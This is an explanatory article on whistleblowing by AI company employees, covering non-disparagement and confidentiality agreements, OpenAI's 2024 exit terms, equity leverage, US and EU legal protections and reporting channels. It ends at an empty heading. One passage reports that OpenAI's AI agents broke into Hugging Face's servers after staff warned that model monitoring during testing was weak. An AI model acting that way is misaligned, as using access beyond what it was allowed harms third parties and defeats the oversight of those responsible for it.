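# Whistleblowing and legal pressure on critics of AI companies: norms, protections and precedents

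## Background: who criticises AI companies and how companies respond

A whistleblower is a person with inside knowledge of an organisation who reports danger or wrongdoing there to someone able to act on it. Whistleblowing in the AI industry drew wide public attention in May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Since then, current and former employees and outside groups have accused AI companies of taking risks with public safety. Companies have responded to some of these critics with contract terms, dismissals, legal demands for documents, lawsuits and public accusations. The company and its critics often agree on what the company did but disagree about its reasons.

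The legal meaning of "whistleblower" is narrower than the everyday one, and it varies. Each federal agency defines the word for its own work, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress. A person whom newspapers call a whistleblower may therefore have no rights under a particular statute.

### The critics

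Current employees see the most of what a company does, but they risk losing their jobs if they criticise it. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This account comes from a letter by members of Congress who relied on The New York Times, as reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

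Former employees of AI companies are often still bound by contracts or hold shares in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in vested equity, meaning shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The three writers are advocates, and Koch runs a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers.

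Outside critics include campaigning nonprofits, academics and independent testers. Most have no inside knowledge and so are not whistleblowers, though a tester whom a company invites in may learn as much as an employee. Testers need access to the models, and companies control that access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites earlier research showing that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so people who do it risk bans or legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for such work.

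### The pressures

People usually sign the relevant contracts long before any dispute. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal specified information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. GAO uses "NDA" for both, but someone bound only by a non-disclosure agreement can still call a former employer reckless based on public facts, which a non-disparagement clause would forbid. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recounts that OpenAI's 2024 exit papers contained both, and that departing employees who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity.

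Retaliation is punishment by an employer, such as dismissal or loss of pay, because someone made a report. *Know Your Rights*, a guide from OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, counts as an adverse action anything that would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern, including demotion, exclusion from meetings, mockery and blacklisting with other employers. Such treatment is unlawful only if it responds to a protected disclosure, which is a report that a law shields from punishment because of its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. An accurate report to the wrong recipient, such as a journalist, may not be protected. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, while the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires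 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. It usually comes during discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other and from people or groups outside the case. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofit groups that had criticised it.

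A company can also sue the critic. A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a weak claim brought to burden a critic with the cost of defence. Such a suit can achieve its purpose even if the company loses. In a well-known example from social media, X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that the company meant to punish the group for its publications.

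Publicly accusing a critic costs a company far less than suing one. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said the dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised and blamed "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right.

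Each of these pressures can have a chilling effect, meaning that people stay silent because they fear legal or financial consequences, whether or not the threat would succeed. An NDA that no court would enforce can still silence someone who does not know it is unenforceable. Most of the specialists who spoke to GAO said that fear of retaliation discourages people from coming forward. GAO's evidence comes from interviews with four agencies and six organisations, which makes the effect credible but does not show how many people at AI companies have kept quiet.

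### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits AI poorly

Most American whistleblower statutes protect people who report lawbreaking, and no general federal statute covers private employees. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes a patchwork of laws for particular industries, such as railways and food. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may help staff of publicly traded companies, but only if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. The Labor Code in California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, goes further by protecting employees who report a breach of any law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company.

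However, a dangerous act can be legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose internal tests show that users can get a new model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. A resourceful prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but until then nobody can be sure that the company has broken the law. An employee who takes the test results to a government agency therefore cannot be sure of protection. Bommasani and colleagues made a similar point in June 2025 about a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy.

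Sayidali and colleagues consider what would have happened if an employee had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and told a government body. They conclude that the employee's protection would have been unclear. Employees did raise a related worry before the break-in, but they raised it with executives.

Employees who warn of dangers have some legal protection, but its scope is often unclear. Illinois protects any employee who in good faith reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as another state that offers protection. Judges in many states also forbid dismissals that violate clearly established public policy, although LawAI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether a court will apply that rule. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some warnings about catastrophic risk, but late amendments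 narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

Confidentiality makes the problem worse. The evidence for a warning about an AI model is likely to include test results, internal messages and technical details. A company can claim much of this as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that the company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a lawful danger is therefore not covered by this immunity either. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that staff may fear breaching their contracts by talking to outside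 reviewers, even when the company has approved the conversations.

Equity makes up a large share of pay at many leading AI companies, and employees usually cannot sell it on an open market. They often have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale whose timing and terms the company controls. A company can therefore hurt a critic financially without dismissing anyone, and can continue to do so after the critic leaves. Equity may also discourage criticism without any threat from the company. If releasing a model raises the value of everyone's shares, an employee who wants to delay the release is arguing against every colleague's financial interests.

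### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies set out this complaint in an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, seven of them former employees and four current. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees, so Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

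The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but in mid-2024 had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They thought that financial incentives made voluntary disclosure unreliable and that special corporate structures would not change this. They said that current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments oversee them effectively. But confidentiality agreements allowed those employees to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to act. The signatories also wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity."

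They asked the companies for four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let these people take their concerns to the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
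4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last commitment is the most demanding for a company, and the signatories made it conditional. Employees should remain free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists, and should use that process first once it does. The letter contains no test for when a process is adequate or has failed, and a worried engineer and a company lawyer would probably disagree.

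### What companies are entitled to protect

The signatories accepted that companies have secrets worth keeping. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a competitor could obtain a company's methods by hiring someone who knew them, and companies would have less reason to invest in research. Some disclosures would also endanger the public, for example by showing hostile governments or criminals how to reproduce a dangerous capability.

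Security gives companies another reason to watch their own staff. A thief who obtains a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run a copy on suitable computers. Bommasani and colleagues treat theft by insiders as a danger, as well as theft by outsiders, and list access controls and insider threat detection among the defences. A company that takes the risk of insider theft seriously will sometimes investigate employees who have done nothing wrong.

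Critics can also be mistaken or malicious, and a company may defend its name against a false accusation. An employee who has raised a safety concern must still follow ordinary rules of conduct. A company that faces a real lawsuit needs evidence, and outsiders may hold some of it. If the company suspects that an opponent is paying for a campaign against it, it has an obvious reason to request documents about that funding.

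How far these interests justify a given act depends on details the public seldom sees. OpenAI says the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 broke clear policies on sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors (2026). Both accounts could be true, since the conversations that lost him the company's trust may also have broken its policies.

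### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

- May 2024: News breaks of OpenAI's exit terms. The company apologises and promises not to enforce them.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees publish the Right to Warn letter.
- 1 July 2024: Anonymous OpenAI employees complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, that the company's NDAs discouraged reports to federal regulators, as Nicodemus (2024) describes.
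- May 2025: Senator Chuck Grassley introduces the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover reports of dangers that break no law.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- Autumn 2025: Nonprofit groups report that OpenAI has sent them subpoenas.
- January 2026: OpenAI fires the senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch.
- June 2026: Grassley and Senator Chris Coons propose nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.
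- 1 October 2026: OpenAI announces that it has dismissed three researchers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).
- 29 October 2026: Twenty House Democrats ask OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and request answers by 13 November.
- 27 November 2026: The Guardian reports a London lecture in which Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, called for a ban on NDAs so that AI insiders can speak. Meta disputes her memoir and her legal case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Wynn-Williams on UK NDA Ban* (2026).

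## Checking what an employee has signed

An employee who is thinking of criticising an AI company has usually signed several documents already, and may be asked to sign more when they leave. These documents restrict different things and carry different penalties. Many of their terms appear together in the exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff, which former employees passed to the news site Vox.

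### The documents

Employees sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and it still binds them after they leave. A company can lawfully use it to protect trade secrets and other sensitive information, such as training methods or security arrangements, but companies often define confidential information very widely. OpenAI's exit release, which repeated the duty of confidentiality, counted staffing, policies, practices and even "philosophies" as proprietary. A former employee who revealed that a safety team had lost half its people might breach a term like that. OpenAI also said it dismissed three researchers in October 2026 for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

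Visitors and contractors sign NDAs too. In a 2024 discussion under a post by the user simeon_c on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one contributor recalled signing OpenAI NDAs at least three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk. The contributor thought them reasonable because they left people free to discuss anything they had learned elsewhere. Another replied that people who were unsure what their NDA covered tended to share almost nothing about the organisation.

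Equity plans set out when shares vest and what happens to them when someone leaves. Companies routinely cancel unvested shares at that point, but Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested shares was "egregious and unusual".

An exit release, often part of a separation agreement, ends the employee's legal claims against the company and may include a non-disparagement clause. Companies normally pay severance in return, so an employee who dislikes the terms can refuse and lose only that payment. A settlement also ends legal claims, but after a dispute has begun, and it often includes a secrecy clause. OSHA officials told GAO that they will not close a retaliation investigation if the parties' settlement restricts reports to the government.

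An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It does not forbid speech, but it removes the jury and keeps most of the dispute out of public view. Under OpenAI's clause, the two sides split the cost of arbitration equally, and the loser generally paid the winner's legal fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already prevents employers from using a clause signed before a dispute to force arbitration of retaliation claims under the Act, and a pending federal bill would do the same for AI whistleblowers, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains.

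Federal agencies consider a contract term unenforceable if it bars people from reporting lawbreaking to those agencies, whichever document the term appears in. According to GAO, the Department of Labor and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, have said so publicly. A contract can put much tighter limits on what an employee tells a journalist or a campaign group.

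### OpenAI's exit agreement

A departing OpenAI employee received a letter and a document called a General Release. Anyone with vested units, OpenAI's share-like form of equity, had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", according to the letter. The release itself lapsed after seven days. By signing it, the employee:

- gave up existing legal claims against the company, including claims for whistleblowing and retaliation, except those that the law does not allow anyone to waive;
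- promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation";
- promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family;
- accepted that, if the company proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees.

The non-disparagement promise had no end date and no exception for true statements or public facts. In return, the employee kept the vested units they had already earned and received nothing else.

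The release allowed the employee to report to government agencies and take part in their investigations. But the employee gave up any money that might result, and had to tell the company's human resources department about any court or agency order compelling them to speak.

Vox described how the company got people to sign. When one former employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Most gave in, but one declined to sign and hired a lawyer. The company then changed its threat, telling him that he could not sell his units in future tender offers unless he signed.

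Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI in 2024, and at the time he believed he had given up his equity by refusing. In the discussion under simeon_c's post, he estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Sayidali and colleagues put its value at nearly $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, although he did not yet know what he would want to say. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement from his hiring still barred him from revealing its secrets.

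Vox made the story public on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). Piper had seen the agreement and reported that even acknowledging its existence would breach it. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy.

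The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then published the documents on 22 May. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, and several clauses in those papers gave OpenAI wide power to cancel former employees' units or block their sale. Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the clauses, since a chief executive can sign a long document without taking in all of it, but it makes it hard to blame the terms on junior staff who exceeded their instructions. OpenAI did not directly answer Vox's question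 about how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge.

OpenAI then went further. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, never to take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed those papers, and to release former employees from existing non-disparagement duties unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Kokotajlo would keep his units if OpenAI honoured the promise about equity.

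Outsiders could not easily verify that the releases had gone out. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post by forum members who compiled a list of former staff, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed and found only five who had publicly reported their release by then. Several people on the list later worked in safety evaluation or AI policy, including at the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes. The low count is weak evidence that people remained bound, because someone whom OpenAI had released might have seen no reason to announce it. However, someone still under the secrecy clause could not have complained.

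On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a complaint they had filed there, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. The 2024 release expressly allowed people to give information to agencies, so it supports the second allegation more clearly than the first. But the complaint also covered other agreements, and the SEC investigates in confidence, so the existence of a complaint reveals little about its merits.

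A month later Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask for the revised agreements and a record of every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities. His staff had asked OpenAI for documents twice in July and had not received them, according to The Washington Post (2024). OpenAI told the newspaper that it had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees" in May and updated its documents. The company did not repeat the exception for mutual agreements.

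These statements date from 2024 and do not prevent OpenAI from changing its papers again. As Bullock and Arnold point out, the promise did not change the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose such terms, and any other developer could propose them too.

### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses, but Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in 2024 that it had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He added that this routine use conflicted with the company's mission, that the company had been removing the clauses since 1 June, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. He said Anthropic would continue to honour its existing obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

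Neel Nanda, who later signed the Right to Warn letter, left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. He accepted a cash payment and signed a non-disparagement agreement that he could not disclose. He had no equity at stake and thought the company had done "nothing shady". In 2024, Anthropic released him from both the non-disparagement and secrecy terms at his request.

An Anthropic employee who refused to sign gave up an extra payment, while an OpenAI employee who refused risked losing pay they had already earned. Anthropic's arrangement is much easier to defend as a voluntary bargain. However, both companies kept the agreements secret, and secrecy harms people who never signed anything. If a former employee praises a company or says nothing about it, listeners cannot tell whether a contract is the reason.

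Much less is public about exit terms at Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft. Companies sometimes enforce non-disparagement terms, as Meta has done through arbitration against its former executive Sarah Wynn-Williams.

### Legal limits on silencing terms

The strongest federal limit is SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits any action to impede someone from communicating with the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that a company can break the rule merely by imposing a silencing agreement, even if it never enforces the agreement and nobody stays silent because of it. The first case came in 2015, when the SEC sanctioned the contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement that required staff to get the company's permission before talking to outsiders. KBR had agreed to change the wording and to tell people who had already signed. The SEC has also penalised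 companies, including BlackRock in 2017, for making departing staff waive whistleblower awards, much as OpenAI's release did. The rule also covers private companies, and the SEC applied it to one, Monolith Resources, in 2023.

By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over efforts to impede reporting, according to GAO, including 11 in the 2024 fiscal year, the most in any year. J.P. Morgan Securities paid the largest penalty, $18 million, in January 2024 over agreements with clients, not employees. In March 2026, GAO still described the SEC as acting against restrictive agreements. But $18 million is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions, and the rule covers only communications with the SEC about securities violations. It may therefore apply to a developer that misleads investors about a dangerous test result, but probably not to one that discloses the danger and goes ahead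 anyway.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act addresses a different risk, being sued for revealing secrets. As Congress passed it in 2016, the Act gives employees immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they confidentially report suspected lawbreaking. The immunity also covers secrets in court filings made under seal, so a dismissed whistleblower can use them as evidence in a retaliation suit. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts about confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that does neither can still sue an employee, but cannot recover punitive-style damages or legal fees under the Act. The text refers to liability under trade secret law but does not mention claims for breach of contract.

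Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces that law, ruled that an employer may not even offer most staff a severance agreement with broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms that waive those rights. The ruling does not cover managers, whom the law excludes, and it may not protect someone who raises concerns about a danger to the public rather than about working conditions. The Board also tends to reverse its own precedents when a new president's appointees take over, so the ruling may no longer hold in late 2026.

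California's Silenced No More Act, in effect since 2022, prohibits exit agreements from including non-disparagement terms that would stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. According to GAO, an agreement with a non-disparagement clause must also state that employees remain free to discuss conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. OpenAI's 2024 release, which California law governed, contained no such plain statement. It exempted information about sexual harassment and rights that employees cannot waive, and few people without a lawyer could work out what the second exemption covered.

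The Act has the usual gap for AI, because a dangerous decision that breaks no law is not an "unlawful act". California's SB 53 narrows the gap by barring contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. But a clause that forbids someone from publicly calling a lawful product launch reckless may still be enforceable.

### Why unenforceable terms still deter people

Two members of Congress asked GAO to study how NDAs affect reports to federal agencies. The study covered four agencies (the SEC, OSHA, the FTC and the IRS) and six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. GAO chose them by judgement and found some of the organisations through referrals.

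Most of the specialists said NDAs discourage reports if they are unclear or too restrictive and do not specify which reporting channels remain open. They expected courts to refuse to enforce very broad agreements, but said employees may not know this. Finding out can cost money, and two specialists said legal fees alone deter employees.

The FTC's evidence is more direct, because its officials described their own investigations. Some potential witnesses had told the officials that an NDA prevented them from talking, and some had refused to cooperate or limited what they would say. Others cooperated only after notifying the company under investigation, as their NDAs required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers.

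GAO did not survey employees, compare companies with and without such agreements, or look specifically at AI companies. Still, there is little reason to expect AI researchers to understand contract law better than other employees, and they often have more money at risk.

### Share sales as leverage after departure

OpenAI's 2023 incorporation papers gave the company absolute discretion over who could take part in its tender offers, in which staff can sell their shares. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that OpenAI had completed at least eight of these sales in five years, paying its employees more than $9 billion. Anthropic ran its first in May 2025. Both companies let former staff sell as well as current staff. Some employees owe tax on their shares before they can sell any, so exclusion from a sale could leave them with a tax bill and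 no cash from the shares to pay it.

The threat to exclude one former employee from tender offers therefore mattered as much as the threat to cancel units. OpenAI could have carried it out and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. When Vox asked about this in May 2024, a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and "we don't expect that to change". That expectation is weaker than the company's promise never to cancel vested equity. Altman's August 2024 statement, as The Washington Post reported it, covered the power to cancel units and did not mention tender offers.

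A stock market listing would remove much of this leverage, though not immediately, because people could then sell without waiting for the company to organise a sale. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company had listed and a further lock-up period had passed. The day after he announced his departure, he publicly called the leading AI companies overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell when they could. Ho evidently felt free to speak despite the locked shares, but his criticism was about finance, and he was not accusing OpenAI of endangering anyone.

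### The signing decision in numbers

Suppose that an employee is leaving with $2 million in vested equity, which makes up 85% of her family's wealth of about $2.35 million. These figures are close to Kokotajlo's. The company asks her to sign a non-disparagement clause and hints that refusing could affect her equity. Suppose also that she would pay up to $20,000 of her own money to stay free to criticise the company. The $20,000 figure and the probabilities below are invented.

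If refusing carries a probability *p* of losing the equity, her average loss is *p* × $2 million. Refusing makes financial sense only if that is less than $20,000, so *p* must be below 1%. At a 5% risk, the average loss is $100,000, five times the benefit.

The average understates the problem, because losing 85% of a family's wealth is much worse than losing a small sum many times. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which assumes that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally. On that assumption, the most she would pay to remove the risk is $2.35 million × (1 − 0.15^*p*), where 0.15 is the share of her wealth that would remain.

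| Chance of losing the equity | Average loss | Most she would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $44,000 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $213,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $407,000 |

A public promise not to cancel equity might cut her estimate of the risk from 5% to 0.5%, but she would still sign, because even the smaller risk costs her slightly more than the freedom to speak is worth to her. Exclusion from tender offers works the same way. If exclusion would make her equity worth 40% less to her, a 10% chance of it costs her $80,000 on average, as much as a 4% chance of losing all the equity.

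The calculation includes only what speaking is worth to her. If her criticism had a one in a thousand chance of preventing an accident that would cost $1 billion, it would be worth $1 million to the public on average, but she alone would be risking her savings.

Her estimate of $20,000 could also be badly wrong, since people often sign before they know what they will want to say. Nanda later wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and had not seriously considered refusing. Kokotajlo refused. Before OpenAI reversed its policy, he wrote that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

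## Choosing whom to tell

Once an employee knows what her contracts forbid, she has to decide whom to warn. The choice affects who can act on the warning, who learns her name and often whether the law protects her. If she gave the same test results to a regulator and a newspaper, the law might protect only the disclosure to the regulator, and she could be fired for the other.

### The possible recipients

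| Recipient | What speaks for it | What it risks | How confidentiality can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Knows the system and may fix the problem the same day | May have made the decision in question | Has to explain the concern to others |
| Internal hotline | Creates a record and may accept anonymous reports | Company staff decide what happens next | The details point to the few people who knew them |
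| Board | Can overrule the chief executive | Relies on executives for its information | Directors ask management for a response |
| State attorney general | Can investigate and sue under state law | Can do little about a lawful danger | Questions to the company reveal what the source knew |
| Federal agency | Can demand evidence and impose penalties | Handles only its own subject | The source's evidence surfaces in a later court case |
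| Congress | Can examine conduct that is legal | Cannot give anyone their job back | A member makes the documents public |
| EU AI Office | Specialises in AI and accepts anonymous reports | May offer little protection to staff outside Europe | The details identify the source, as with a hotline |
| Advocacy group | Can publicise the problem and lobby for new laws | Cannot compel answers, and the law seldom protects the source | The company subpoenas the group's files |
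| Journalist | Can create public pressure within days | The law often does not protect the source | The company traces a leaked document through its access logs |

Most people first raise a problem inside their own organisation. *Call on AI Companies*, a LessWrong post, cites data from the SEC's whistleblower programme showing that three-quarters of award recipients had done this. It is often sensible at an AI company, because an alarming test result may have a dull explanation that a colleague can quickly give. But executives can hear a warning and carry on, as OpenAI's reportedly did when two employees told them about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in.

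The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department, because company lawyers must act for the company. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from Karl Koch's nonprofit, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, quotes this advice. It also cites a finding by Kohn and colleagues that in more than nine out of ten retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower statutes, the employee had reported internally. This is weaker evidence that internal reporting is riskier than it looks, because if three-quarters of all whistleblowers reported internally, they would account for three-quarters of the retaliation cases even if both routes were equally dangerous. The true share is probably higher than three-quarters, since people who never go beyond their employer cannot win an SEC award.

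The Supreme Court's 2018 ruling in *Digital Realty* is a better reason for caution. It held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's whistleblower programme, does not protect people from retaliation if they report only to their employer.

Government agencies can compel answers, and SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from impeding reports to the SEC. But agencies can be overloaded. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and, according to critics, has only 30 to 50 staff to sift them. The SEC would probably not act on a warning about a dangerous model if no securities rule had been breached. The California attorney general's hotline is a more natural place for a report under SB 53.

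The EU AI Office, the European Commission's centre for AI governance, opened its own whistleblowing channel in late November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI providers can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can submit documents in any official EU language, then follow the report and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving a name (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission also runs a complaints form that requires a name and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*), so an insider who uses that form by mistake gives up her anonymity.

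The AI Whistleblower Initiative warned that people reporting breaches of the AI Act would have no protection from retaliation until August 2026, unless another EU law already covered the breach. An employee in California can use the tool if her employer supplies models in Europe, but EU law may do little to stop an American employer from dismissing her.

Journalists can get results quickly. Vox's reporting in May 2024 led OpenAI to abandon its threat to employees' equity within about a week. However, American law seldom protects a private-sector employee who goes to the press. The main pending federal bill would cover reports to supervisors, regulators, the US attorney general and Congress, but not public disclosure, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). EU law protects going public in a few situations, such as when the authorities have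 failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

An advocacy group may understand AI better than a newspaper does, but it cannot guarantee secrecy either. OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025 showed that a company in a lawsuit may demand a group's files even when the group is not part of the case.

### What the developers' policies promise

In January 2026, OpenAI expanded its Raising Concerns Policy from three pages to 13 (OpenAI, 2026). The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in its section on the EU. Staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the compliance team manages. The team can reply without learning who made the report, and OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify that person.

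OpenAI treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating the company's AI safety policies. Investigators gather documents, interview people and try to determine whether someone broke a rule. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and, unless there are extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days.

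An AI safety concern might be that a model's safeguards are too weak, or that OpenAI is not following its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Compliance staff review such a concern by checking whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They may pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation and has no deadline. An engineer who considers a lawful launch reckless may learn only that the right executives thought about the concern and went ahead. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this approach, since experts disagree in good faith about safety and a compliance officer cannot settle whether a model is safe.

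OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports with a reasonable belief, and says it may dismiss people who retaliate. Staff may go to public authorities, including Congress, without telling the company. But its policy lists leaks to the media and other unauthorised disclosures to third parties as misconduct that colleagues should report. In a separate statement, OpenAI (2026) said revealing trade secrets remains prohibited except in protected disclosures.

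The policy's promise about outside reports covers only reports to public authorities. It therefore would not have covered the conversations with safety organisations that the dismissed researcher Mikita Balesni says led OpenAI to lose trust in him.

Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, assesses nine AI companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. In its survey answers for the index, Anthropic said its February 2026 update added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. A broader policy for violations of law and other company rules remains internal.

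Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but Google's code of conduct lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce. Meta gives its staff a whistleblower policy and publishes a summary of it in its code of conduct. Meta is also developing a procedure for reporting AI dangers. It will allow anonymous reports, but every report will ultimately reach the chief AI officer, among others, which is awkward if the complaint is about that officer's own decision.

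xAI has no public policy either. It has stated that employees can raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies, which is much narrower than a right to report any serious danger.

### The publication campaign and the scores

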